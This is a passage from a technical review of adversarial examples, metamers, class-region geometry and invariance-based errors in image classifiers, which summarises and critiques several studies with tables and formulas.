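The proposed remedy trains a second classifier to read the label from z_n, while the main network learns to make this impossible. If p is the probability that the main network gives to the correct label and q is the second classifier's, the new loss is

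−log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n)

The main network minimises this sum and the second classifier maximises it. A further term encourages the scores and the unused variables to be independent of each other.

Jacobsen and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when the pictures change after training. It has three assumptions:

- Training has removed all information about the label from the unused variables.
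- The change in the pictures doesn't put any back.
- The scores don't tell us more about the label when we also know the unused variables than they do alone.

The third assumption rules out cases where the class depends on a combination of the two parts, such as when two pixels identify a digit only through the product of their signs. The theorem states that, under these assumptions, the scores carry as much information about the label as the original pictures. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, that the scores carry all the label information left in the changed pictures. If the change blurs every digit beyond recognition, no loss function can recover the lost information.

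To measure the effect, the researchers added an easy clue to the MNIST training digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of the picture revealed the class. In the other, each class had its own background texture. At test time, they removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random. The table gives the resulting error rates. All the networks made almost no errors while the clue was present.

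| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

Jacobsen and colleagues emphasise improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points, but these compare the last row with the first, which differ in both loss and architecture. On the same invertible network, the new loss lowered the error rate by 22 and 14 points. The network still misread a third of the digits when one pixel was removed, while its error rate on ordinary MNIST is below 0.4%.

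The single-pixel task also shows how the two kinds of error can share a cause. A network that relies on one pixel reacts too strongly to that pixel and too weakly to the shape of the digit.

With the new loss, when the researchers held an ordinary digit's scores fixed and varied the unused variables, the resulting metamers differed in style but kept the digit's identity. However, a classifier given only the unused variables got 72% of the test digits right, so the theorem's first assumption did not hold in practice. The reported tests cover only MNIST and its variants, and photographs contain many more ways to recognise a class.

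Cross-entropy also can't be the only cause. Sabour and colleagues repeated their attack on an untrained CaffeNet with random weights. With orthonormal random weights and a budget of 10/255, the attack reduced the distance to the guide's activations to 12%, the same as for the trained network. The structure of a deep network is apparently enough to let pictures of different things have nearly the same activations. Training with cross-entropy doesn't remove the problem, but this result doesn't show that it creates the problem.

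### What people recognise in metamers

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested on people what Jacobsen and colleagues had judged by eye. Feather's team started with white noise and changed it by gradient descent until its activations at one stage of a network nearly matched those of a natural picture. They kept the resulting image, called a metamer, only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of pictures and the network gave the metamer the same class as the natural picture. Participants then assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

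If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should still be able to name the object in the metamer. The test doesn't require the metamer to look identical to the original, because people can see differences that are irrelevant to the class, and a good classifier may ignore them.

People could recognise metamers from the networks' early stages, which closely resembled the original pictures. Recognition fell at later stages and was near chance at the last ones. This happened in all ten standard networks, including several that ranked near the top of a benchmark for predicting brain responses. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. The result was the same when people tried to identify words in metamers from two networks trained to recognise speech.

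The search started from noise, and an input can change in most directions without changing a late layer's output, so much of the noise could remain. The experiment therefore shows that a network's pre-images contain a great many unrecognisable inputs, while the metamers of Jacobsen and colleagues look like natural pictures of another class. The unrecognisable inputs are still a failure of the network, since people would not put them in the same category as the original object.

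Feather and colleagues also tested four networks trained without labels to give similar representations to different crops or colourings of the same picture. Their late metamers were about as hard to recognise as those of networks trained with labels. This is further evidence against cross-entropy as the only cause, though a broader version of the explanation still fits. Training a network to match two versions of a picture also rewards it for finding enough clues to match them, and does little to encourage the use of any others.

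Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't help either.

### Adversarial training helps in part

Adversarially trained networks had more recognisable metamers than standard ones in every comparison between image classifiers. Training with random changes of the same size did not make metamers more recognisable. Smoothness does not fully explain the improvement, because adding a preference for smooth pictures to the search helped a standard network's metamers less than adversarial training did. Metamers from late layers of the adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than natural pictures.

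More robust networks did not reliably produce metamers that people could recognise better, however. Across 26 image models, robustness and human recognition of the metamers correlated at 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more often. That version smooths its activations before reducing their resolution, so that fine detail doesn't turn into false coarse patterns.

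A network can be robust and still fail the metamer test, because the two tests cover different sets of pictures. It is robust if every picture that people can't tell apart from a given picture of a cat also gets the answer "cat". It passes the metamer test if every picture with the same activations as that cat picture also looks like a cat to people. A robust network can still give noise the same activations as the cat picture.

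Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in graph neural networks, which classify linked items, called nodes. On Cora, a standard dataset, they replaced the nodes' features with synthetic ones whose cosine similarity to the originals was only 0.11. One common type of graph network still gave 96.4% of the nodes the same label as before. Adversarial training reduced this invariance in all six architectures tested but did not remove it. No people judged whether the nodes were alike, and cosine similarity is a rough substitute for their judgement.

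### Invariances that belong to one network

Feather and colleagues tested whether networks could recognise each other's metamers. Other networks generally couldn't recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, and neither could people. The metamers that other networks did recognise were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of a network's invariance is therefore specific to that network, and the task doesn't require it.

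Networks differ in which images they merge, whereas ordinary adversarial examples often fool several networks at once. Similar weights, shared features and a common data manifold are explanations of what networks have in common, so they can't account for these differences. Adversarial training made one network's metamers more recognisable to other networks, which suggests that it removes some of the merging peculiar to each network.

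People might also have private invariances, but nobody can test this in the same way, because the search needs access to the activations. Feather and colleagues doubt that such invariances are unavoidable, since changes in training and architecture reduced them in networks. *MAME* proposes a search for metamers that uses human perceptual feedback.

If the unrecognisable part of a metamer comes from one network's quirks, matching several networks at once should remove it. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They adjusted a picture for ten steps on one network, then ten on the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. Networks outside the group gave late-stage metamers the expected class 41.9% of the time on average, compared with usually less than 20% in most earlier experiments. Late-stage metamers were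 recognisable when made with groups of convolutional networks, but not with groups of standard vision transformers. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often misclassified.

The gain fits the idea of private quirks, but it may have a simpler cause. Four networks constrain a picture more than one does, so it can vary in fewer directions and has less room for noise, even if the networks share nothing in particular. Lukas and colleagues also relied on other networks and numerical measures of image quality instead of human participants.

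The invariances researchers find also depend on how they search. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) tried to hold only one output fixed, such as a network's score for "cup", while making the picture as different as possible from a reference picture, measured at an earlier stage of processing. Their method tries pictures from a generator trained on natural images and keeps the most successful, without using gradients. The pictures it found for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were further from the reference than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. The chosen score still fell by 34% on average.

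When the search made the pixels as different as possible, it mainly changed brightness and contrast. At a middle layer it changed texture and colour, and at a deep layer it changed the viewpoint or added more objects of the same kind. In a test with 25 people and 12 categories, pictures from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise at every depth than those from a standard one. But as the search moved to deeper layers, pictures from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise, while those from the standard network became easier.

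The trend in the standard network differs from the one Feather and colleagues found with metamers. The two methods explore different parts of the pre-image, because a metamer has to match a whole layer, whereas Tausani and colleagues match one number and push everything else as far away as they can. Their generator also tends to produce natural-looking pictures, so the search is unlikely to end in the noise that fills many metamers made from late layers. The decline with depth may not occur with all adversarial training. When the network had trained against L-infinity changes instead of L2 ones, other networks trained the same way recognised its pictures equally well or better as the search went deeper.

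## How far a class region extends through image space

A class region is the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class, usually above a stated confidence. Metamers are individual members of such sets, and a few of them show little about the shape of the whole region. If the region for "goose" passes close to every photograph of a dog, its shape could explain both why the network classifies some near copies of dog photographs as geese and why a tiny change to a dog photograph is enough to produce one.

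### From a goose to a dog

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, wrote an algorithm called level set traversal. It starts at a photograph of one class and moves towards a photograph of another while keeping the network's confidence in the first class high. Let x be the current picture, t the target photograph, and g the gradient at x of the loss for the starting class. Each step is

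x ← x + η · [ (t − x) − ((g·(t − x)) / ‖g‖²) · g ] − clip(εg)

The term in square brackets is the direct path to the target minus its component along the gradient. The result is perpendicular to the gradient, so a short step in that direction hardly changes the confidence. Small losses of confidence still build up because the network's output curves. The last term compensates with a small step that lowers the loss, changing no pixel value by more than ε. The algorithm stops if confidence falls more than a set amount below its starting value.

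In one example, the path from a photograph of a goose ended at a picture that looks like a Scottish terrier, and a standard ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. The table gives averages for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five random targets from other classes. DeiT-S is a vision transformer. The last two columns cover mixtures of pictures, either along the straight line from the source to an end picture or inside the triangle whose corners are the source and two end pictures.

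| Network | Typical difference from target (of 255 steps) | Confidence at source | Along lines | Inside triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the standard networks, the end picture is an ordinary adversarial example, a dog with faint changes that the network classifies as a goose. The new finding is that the network also classifies every blend on the straight line between this picture and the real goose as a goose. Pictures from a standard targeted attack are not connected to natural pictures in this way. When Balasubramanian and colleagues blended a natural picture with an attacked picture that the network put in the same class, the median confidence over 1,000 pairs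 fell almost to zero partway along the line.

A set is star-shaped if it has a centre from which the straight line to every other member stays inside the set. The goose region isn't star-shaped around the goose photograph, because the attacked pictures also belong to the region and the straight lines from the photograph to them leave it. The photograph still resembles such a centre in that a limb reaches from it towards every target the researchers tried. In the standard ResNet-50, these limbs seem fairly narrow. The researchers measured 66 evenly spaced points in each triangle. If these form a grid with 11 points to a side, 21 of them lie on the two lines from the source, and the other 45 have an average confidence of only about 0.37.

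High dimension helps explain why the algorithm gets so close to its target. An ImageNet input has 150,528 dimensions, and the gradient takes up only one of them. If the gradient's direction is unrelated to the difference between a goose and a dog, removing the part of a step that lies along the gradient typically changes the step by about 0.26% of its length. A related explanation applies to the straight lines. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small pieces of image space, so a line that crosses n pieces meets n gradients, and at least 150,528 − n independent directions are at right angles to all of them.

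The gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like visible objects, so removing them takes away more of the dog. The end pictures for these networks sometimes show traces of the source. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the largest change to a single value averaged 0.75 of the full brightness range, compared with 0.05 for the standard version. Balasubramanian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adversarial training makes networks more invariant, because the robust ResNet-50 kept much higher confidence inside the triangles. The corners of its triangles hold more of the source picture, which may explain part of the difference. For DeiT-S, confidence inside the triangles was about 80% of the source's confidence with or without adversarial training.

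### One alteration, two errors

Many applications use a model's embedding, the list of numbers it computes to represent a picture, instead of a class score. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, looked for the same two errors in embeddings. Their main model was ImageBind, which represents pictures, text and other kinds of input as embeddings of 1,024 numbers in a shared space. They altered a picture by gradient descent until its embedding nearly matched that of an unrelated picture, much as Sabour and colleagues had done with hidden activations. The search took between 3,000 and 25,000 steps, depending on the step size, and the altered picture looked the same as the original.

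Like the metamers of Jacobsen and colleagues, the altered picture is a sensitivity error relative to the original picture and an invariance error relative to the unrelated one. ImageBind's own classifier, which relies on the embedding and which the researchers left unchanged, put the altered picture in the unrelated picture's class. Any other application that relies on the embedding would be misled too. In a follow-up, *Unaligning Everything* (2024), Salman, Shams and Liu altered pictures to match the embeddings of unrelated texts.

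They report success on every picture they tried and on several other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin. As evidence that the changes are invisible, they give examples and pixel differences, but no tests on people.

ImageBind's derivatives show how the two errors can occur together. The model has only 1,024 outputs, so at least 149,504 directions leave the embedding unchanged for very small steps. The embedding changed about a hundred times as fast along the directions the search followed as along random ones, and about 10,000 times as fast as along the flat ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the same contrast for an invertible linear map, using the ratio of the most to the least that the map can stretch a change. If this ratio is large, the map must either overreact to some changes or nearly ignore others.

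### Measuring the dimension of a region

Salvatore and colleagues went further and proposed that the sheer extent of class regions is the origin of adversarial examples. They call the region for class c the network's perceptual manifold, and define it as every picture with pixel values between 0 and 1 for which

p(c | x) > 0.9

To sample the class region, they started from a picture of noise, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then changed the picture by gradient ascent on ln p(c | x), clipped values to the allowed range, and stopped once the confidence passed 0.9. For CIFAR-10, they used up to a million samples and estimated the region's dimension in two ways.

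The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal axes of the sample, it is

d_PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

If the samples vary equally along k axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is k.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of samples within a distance r grows like rᵈ, so the share of samples for which r₂/r₁ exceeds some value μ is

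μ⁻ᵈ

The method finds the dimension d that best fits the measured ratios. The median ratio is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. With too few samples the estimate is too low, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so large estimates are lower bounds.

The table compares the regions with natural photographs of the same classes. CLIP has no fixed classes, so its region for a text contains the pictures whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the text's embedding. For the ResNet-50, the threshold was 0.8.

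| Model | Input values | Photographs: participation ratio | Region: participation ratio | Photographs: two neighbours | Region: two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 3,060 | 20 | ≥ 500 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" at CIFAR-10 size | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | ≥ 412 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | 20 | > 135,000 | 45 | ≥ 3,450 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | 20 | > 130,000 | – | – |

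As a control, the researchers gave CLIP a meaningless string of letters. The string's region had the same dimension as the regions for real scenes, within statistical error, and samples from all the regions looked like noise. The dimension therefore does not depend on the meaning of the text. This is consistent with the regions consisting mostly of noise, but the same result would occur if the estimate mainly reflected the noise from which the search began.

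They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. As robust accuracy rose, the average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. The ratio also varied between classes within a network. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, it was 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs, and the samples were unrecognisable. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some samples from those classes looked like the right animal. Among robust ImageNet networks, the ratio also fell as robust accuracy rose.

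### The argument for a shared cause

Salvatore and colleagues reason that a class region that extends in nearly every direction fills so much of image space that every picture lies close to it. The cat region then contains vast numbers of pictures that no person would call a cat, and the network merges them all into one class. The region also passes close to every photograph of a dog, so a small change to the photograph can move it into the cat region. To make the network robust, training would have to reduce the dimension of its class regions to roughly that of human concepts.

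They illustrate the argument with a toy model, in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these directions, the distance between the picture and the ellipsoid's centre is the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, and the square of that difference averages 1/6. With D = 3,072, this term is 509 for d = 20, 470 for d = 250 and 2 for d = 3,060.

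The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid extends. In these directions, the picture is about √(d/6) from the centre and the ellipsoid reaches a distance R, which Salvatore and colleagues define as the root mean square of its radii. In their simulation they drew the radii evenly from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3. For d = 3,060, the second term is then (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, and the total is 13.

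Their simulation gave about 50 for ellipsoids of full dimension. A direct calculation of the nearest point on such an ellipsoid gives about 52, so the simulation is probably right and the formula's estimate is too low. The formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, which leaves out the effect of the short axes. A picture can easily lie outside an ellipsoid along an axis of length 6, even if other axes have length 30.

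Either figure is too large to explain attacks at the usual budget. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of 3.02. An attack would have to move a picture about four times as far to cover a squared distance of 50, so in the toy model an attack within the budget can't push a typical picture into this region. Real standard networks, however, have essentially no robust accuracy at that budget. The toy model shows that distance can shrink as dimension grows, but it doesn't reproduce the fragility of real networks.

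The radii matter as much as the dimension. The researchers chose them to match the estimated volume of a standard network's region. If every radius were 1, an ellipsoid of full dimension would be at a squared distance of about 468, almost as far away as a single point would be. The participation ratio doesn't reflect this difference, because it stays the same when all the samples shrink towards their average. A cube with sides of length ½ has the full 3,072 dimensions but fills only about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the space of possible pictures. A high dimension alone therefore doesn't show that a region contains exponentially more pictures than a human concept.

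### What the samples inherit from noise

In the strict mathematical sense, every class region has the full 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is, because the network's confidence varies continuously and the region therefore contains small balls of pictures. The set of pictures that people would call cats also has full dimension, because a picture of a cat with a little noise added is still a picture of a cat. Dimension in this sense is therefore uninformative. Salvatore and colleagues instead measured how widely a particular sample spreads, and they compared a sample grown from noise with a sample of photographs.

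The starting noise has a large effect on the result. Before any search, a million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/10⁶), or 3,063. The standard network's region had a ratio of 3,060. For the regions with the highest dimension, the search had to change the starting noise only slightly to produce its samples.

If the search had started from photographs of dogs, the samples would probably have had about the same low dimension as the photographs. Suppose the values in these photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25, and a random-looking change of squared length 3 is enough to reach the cat region. The change would raise the participation ratio only from 10 to about 10.3. The same cat region would then appear to have 10 dimensions or 3,060, depending on where the search started.

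In the most robust networks, the search moved a squared distance of about 600, more than twice the total variance of the noise (256). It overwrote most of the starting picture, so the samples reflect what the network's gradients produce. This weakens the evidence for a second prediction that Salvatore and colleagues tested, that lower-dimensional regions should be further from a random picture. They found a clear trend of this kind, but the further the search moves, the less of the starting noise remains, so the measured dimension would tend to fall as the distance grows, whatever the region's true shape.

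The small distances in standard networks do show that high-confidence pictures of every class lie close to almost any noise picture, much as isoperimetry predicts for any set that fills a fair share of the image cube. But photographs are not typical points of that cube, so a region can be close to noise without being close to photographs. For example, the earlier linear classifier separates dark pictures from bright ones, and the average brightness of noise is very close to its boundary. If the classifier's scores rise steeply enough, a search from noise reaches the bright region after a squared distance of less than 0.1, and the samples have a participation ratio of about 3,060. A dark photograph, with values near 0.25, is at a squared distance of 192 from that region. This classifier looks as bad as the standard network by both measurements, yet no attack within the usual budget can fool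 it.

Salvatore and colleagues checked for this problem by starting the search from natural images of other classes and aiming for "truck". These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and rose and fell closely with them across networks. So in trained networks, a class region that is closer to noise also seems to be closer to photographs, at least for "truck".

### Random slices through image space

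In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), which shares two authors with the 2026 paper, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues avoided the dependence on noise by estimating the dimension of class regions from random slices through image space. In three-dimensional space, two planes almost always meet, while two lines usually miss each other. More generally, flat sets of dimensions a and b in a D-dimensional space meet if a + b is at least D. So if a random s-dimensional slice is just large enough to hit a region reliably, the region's effective dimension is about D − s.

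Fort and colleagues passed each slice through a training photograph of a different class and searched only that slice for a picture that the network would assign to the chosen class with at least 50% confidence. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, slices with far fewer than 100 dimensions were enough to find one, so every region had an effective dimension above 3,000. Starting from other kinds of picture made no difference.

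This supports the claim that class regions are easy to reach from almost anywhere. But networks that were more robust to random noise and other ordinary corruptions had regions of higher dimension, not lower. The dimension also rose with network width and the number of training pictures, and fell when the researchers trained on random labels. Overall, they concluded in 2022 that better and more robust networks have regions of higher dimension.

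The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the older study measured resistance to random damage and the newer one measured resistance to attacks. The methods also measure different things. The slicing method measures how large a region appears from a given photograph, so a region can score higher by being bigger or closer to that photograph. Still, a high dimension can't be a defect in itself if it also accompanies better generalisation.

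The one exception was averaging the predictions of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. With few networks, the size of the slice needed grew roughly in proportion to their number. Fort and colleagues explain that the average is confident only where the networks' regions overlap, and that the regions of separately trained networks seem to be oriented fairly randomly.

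### A fixed threshold for networks of different confidence

Standard networks often have a confidence of at least 95% on CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, while robust ones have 60% to 70%. At a confidence threshold of 90%, a standard network's cat region therefore includes most of its correctly classified cats, while a robust network's region leaves out typical cats and includes only pictures with unusually strong evidence for the class. The robust network's region could be smaller and further away just because its confidence is lower.

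A network's confidence can change without any change in its robustness. Dividing all its class scores by 3 changes none of its answers, so its robust accuracy stays the same at any perturbation budget. But the division shrinks the region that the network assigns to a class with at least 0.9 confidence. With two classes, that confidence requires the scores to differ by at least 2.2, so the original scores would have to differ by at least 6.6. A fairer comparison between networks would set each one's threshold at its typical confidence on photographs it classifies correctly.

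The problem is more extreme in the CLIP experiment. Photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple description of what they show, and white noise reaches about 0.25. The threshold of 0.6 therefore excludes ordinary photographs of cats from the region for "a photo of a cat". The region contains only images that the search has pushed to a similarity far above that of natural photographs.

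The search failed to reach 0.9 for dogs in one robust network and for horses in another. Both classes had some of the lowest dimensions in other robust networks, so leaving out these two cases probably made the trend look slightly weaker than it is.

### A correlation across 18 networks

None of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce the dimension of its regions. Salvatore and colleagues present this as support for their prediction, since the trend appeared anyway. The lack of such training also means that nobody has tested how changing the dimension affects robustness.

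Adversarial training could produce both of the correlated effects, higher robust accuracy and lower dimension. It raises robust accuracy by moving the decision boundary away from photographs. It also makes the network respond to broad visible shapes instead of fine noise, so a search for an image that the network confidently classifies as a horse produces something like a horse each time. Samples that share a shape vary in fewer directions, so they have a lower participation ratio. The response to broad shapes would also explain why the samples become recognisable in the classes with the lowest dimension.

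Researchers could test whether high dimension causes the fragility or is only a by-product by adding a penalty on the spread of the samples to ordinary training and then measuring robust accuracy. If high dimension is the cause, the penalty should make the network more robust without adversarial images in the training set. If it is only a by-product, the dimension could fall while a change of 8/255 still changed almost every prediction.

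## When robustness to small changes hides real changes of class

Adversarial training pushes a network to give the same answer for every picture within the perturbation budget of a training picture. This is correct only if all those pictures have the same true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al.) showed that this condition often fails for handwritten digits, and that networks with high robust accuracy then miss real changes of class.

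### A budget that spans two classes

Let O(x) be the class that people would give an input x, and let f be a classifier that is right about x. An invariance example within a budget ε is an input x* that people can still classify and for which

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x*) = f(x), but O(x*) ≠ O(x)

The earlier definition of invariance-based examples set no limit on the size of the change.

Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an input x a different true class. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, and the true class depends only on whether the first one is positive. For the point (0.5, 0), ε* is 0.5. A network that gives the same answer everywhere within 0.6 of this point must be wrong at (−0.1, 0). A network that is constant only within 0.4 avoids that error, but it may still change its answer at (0.5, 0.5), where the true class is the same. No radius rules out both errors, because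 the norm weights both coordinates equally, but the true class depends only on the first.

The same problem occurs in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm left the bird recognisable.

### Altering digits within the budget

The experiment used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become strongly robust. The algorithm alters the digits without using any network. For each test digit, it rotates, shifts, skews and resizes training digits of other classes to find a close match. It then blends the test digit towards that match as far as an L-infinity limit of 0.3 or 0.4 allows. Another version limits the number of changed pixels, and its successful examples changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits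 by hand in an image editor.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who judged it chose the same new class.

| Alteration | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, by algorithm | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by algorithm | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by algorithm | 37% |
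| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

The next table compares each network's ordinary robust accuracy with how often it gave the new class that people saw in the successful alterations. ABS and Binary-ABS are two defences from another team.

| Network | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
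| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The two networks with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 missed every real change of class at that budget. But the percentages for 0.3 appear to come from only 21 digits, and the standard network also missed two thirds of them. Robust training therefore seems to worsen a weakness that the standard network already has. In some of the disagreements, the network may have chosen a third class, which isn't an invariance error.

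Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people. A network trained at 0.2 missed more real changes of class of size 0.3 and above than a standard network did, even though its robust accuracy against attacks of size 0.3 was only 6%.

### A correct certificate for the wrong property

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer. One network defended this way had such a proof for 87% of MNIST test digits at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits the algorithm altered for that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time.

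The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays constant, which is correct only where the true class stays constant too. If the digits altered by hand are typical, a change of at most 0.4 can give 88% of digits a new class. At least 75% of digits would then have a certificate and also lie within 0.4 of an image with a different true class. The network would be wrong somewhere within 0.4 of each of these digits, so its real robust accuracy would be at most 25%.

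This kind of robustness is easy on MNIST because nearly all the pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding them undoes a change of 0.4. But people can still read the grey strokes that such a change adds. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a forerunner of this work, had suggested that some defences with extremely high scores were overfitted to peculiarities of MNIST.

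### Overly robust features

Ordinary test digits don't reveal these errors. The closest MNIST training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so a network can give the same answer everywhere within 0.3 of each one and still match every training label. The altered digits lie in the gaps between MNIST's examples, but people can still read them.

To do well on new digits, such a network also needs features that still predict the label after changes larger than ε*. Tramèr and colleagues call these features overly robust. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than ½ predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and noise of 0.4 hardly affects this number. For digits in general, it is presumably a very weak predictor.

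They studied the idea in an artificial task. Each input has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1, and these values:

- x₁ = z/2. Its sign defines the true class, so a change of just over ½ can reverse the class.
- x₂ equals z with probability ½(1 + 1/k), and −z otherwise.
- Each of d further values is Gaussian, with mean z/√d and variance k.

In the real world, k is large. When k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. Collecting a tidy dataset removes unusual inputs, which the model represents by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. When α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time. A small share δ of the labels is wrong.

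According to the theorem, a classifier that uses only x₂ has an accuracy of at least 1 − α/2 on this dataset, even against L-infinity changes of 0.99. (The proof leaves out the wrong labels, which can lower this figure by up to δ.) But an attacker can reverse x₁ within the same budget without changing x₂. So despite its almost perfect robust accuracy, the classifier can be made to disagree with the true class on every input.

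A further claim in the theorem, that the most accurate classifier on the dataset is vulnerable to changes of order 1/√d, doesn't follow from the assumptions. Since x₁ reveals the true class exactly and the label errors are unrelated to the other values, the most accurate classifier can use x₁ alone, and no change smaller than ½ can fool it. The claim holds only if the learner can't read x₁ perfectly, which the paper mentions only as an alternative set-up.

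### Proposed remedies

If we know that a feature shouldn't affect the class, we can vary it at random during training so that the network stops relying on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by rotating and shifting digits before each training attack. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on altered digits, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network. The test also favoured this method, because the algorithm that altered the digits uses rotations and shifts.

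Another approach is to replace the norm with a better measure of similarity. An ideal measure would place every input of x's class closer to x than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, we could classify every input correctly by keeping one example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example. Conversely, with a perfect classifier, we could define the distance as 0 within a class and 1 between classes. An imperfect measure could still improve on the norm.

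Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried an imperfect one. On CIFAR-10, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 had lowered the clean accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute such losses to attacked pictures that have partly changed class, such as a frog that begins to look like a deer but keeps the label "frog". The training itself may also have been going badly. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, the larger budget lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 as well, from 19.3% to 10.1%.

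Once the budget is large, their method alternates between two kinds of attack. The first penalizes LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, so the attacked picture should keep its class, and the network is trained to keep its prediction. The second has no penalty and may change the class, so the network is trained towards a mixture of its predictions for the original and for a more strongly attacked version. Addepalli and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods at both budgets. However, they had to compute LPIPS with an adversarially trained network for it to separate pictures that keep their class from pictures that change class. The measure therefore depends on already having a fairly good robust classifier, much as the theorem would lead us to expect.

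We can also train on invariance examples directly. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, made 500 altered MNIST digits with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues and asked ten people to label them. The human labels mattered because the algorithm's labels were often wrong, and training on those did severe damage. The table gives accuracy on unaltered digits, on digits attacked with a budget of 0.3, and on 100 digits that people had altered by hand.

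| Training | Unaltered | Attacked | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of example together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Using both kinds together scored 13 points higher than adversarial training alone on the digits altered by hand but 10 points lower on the attacked digits, so the trade-off remained. At one moment during training the two scores reached 76% and 87%, which suggests that a better compromise is possible, but choosing that moment by its test results would overstate the gain.

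### Attacked photographs that people relabel

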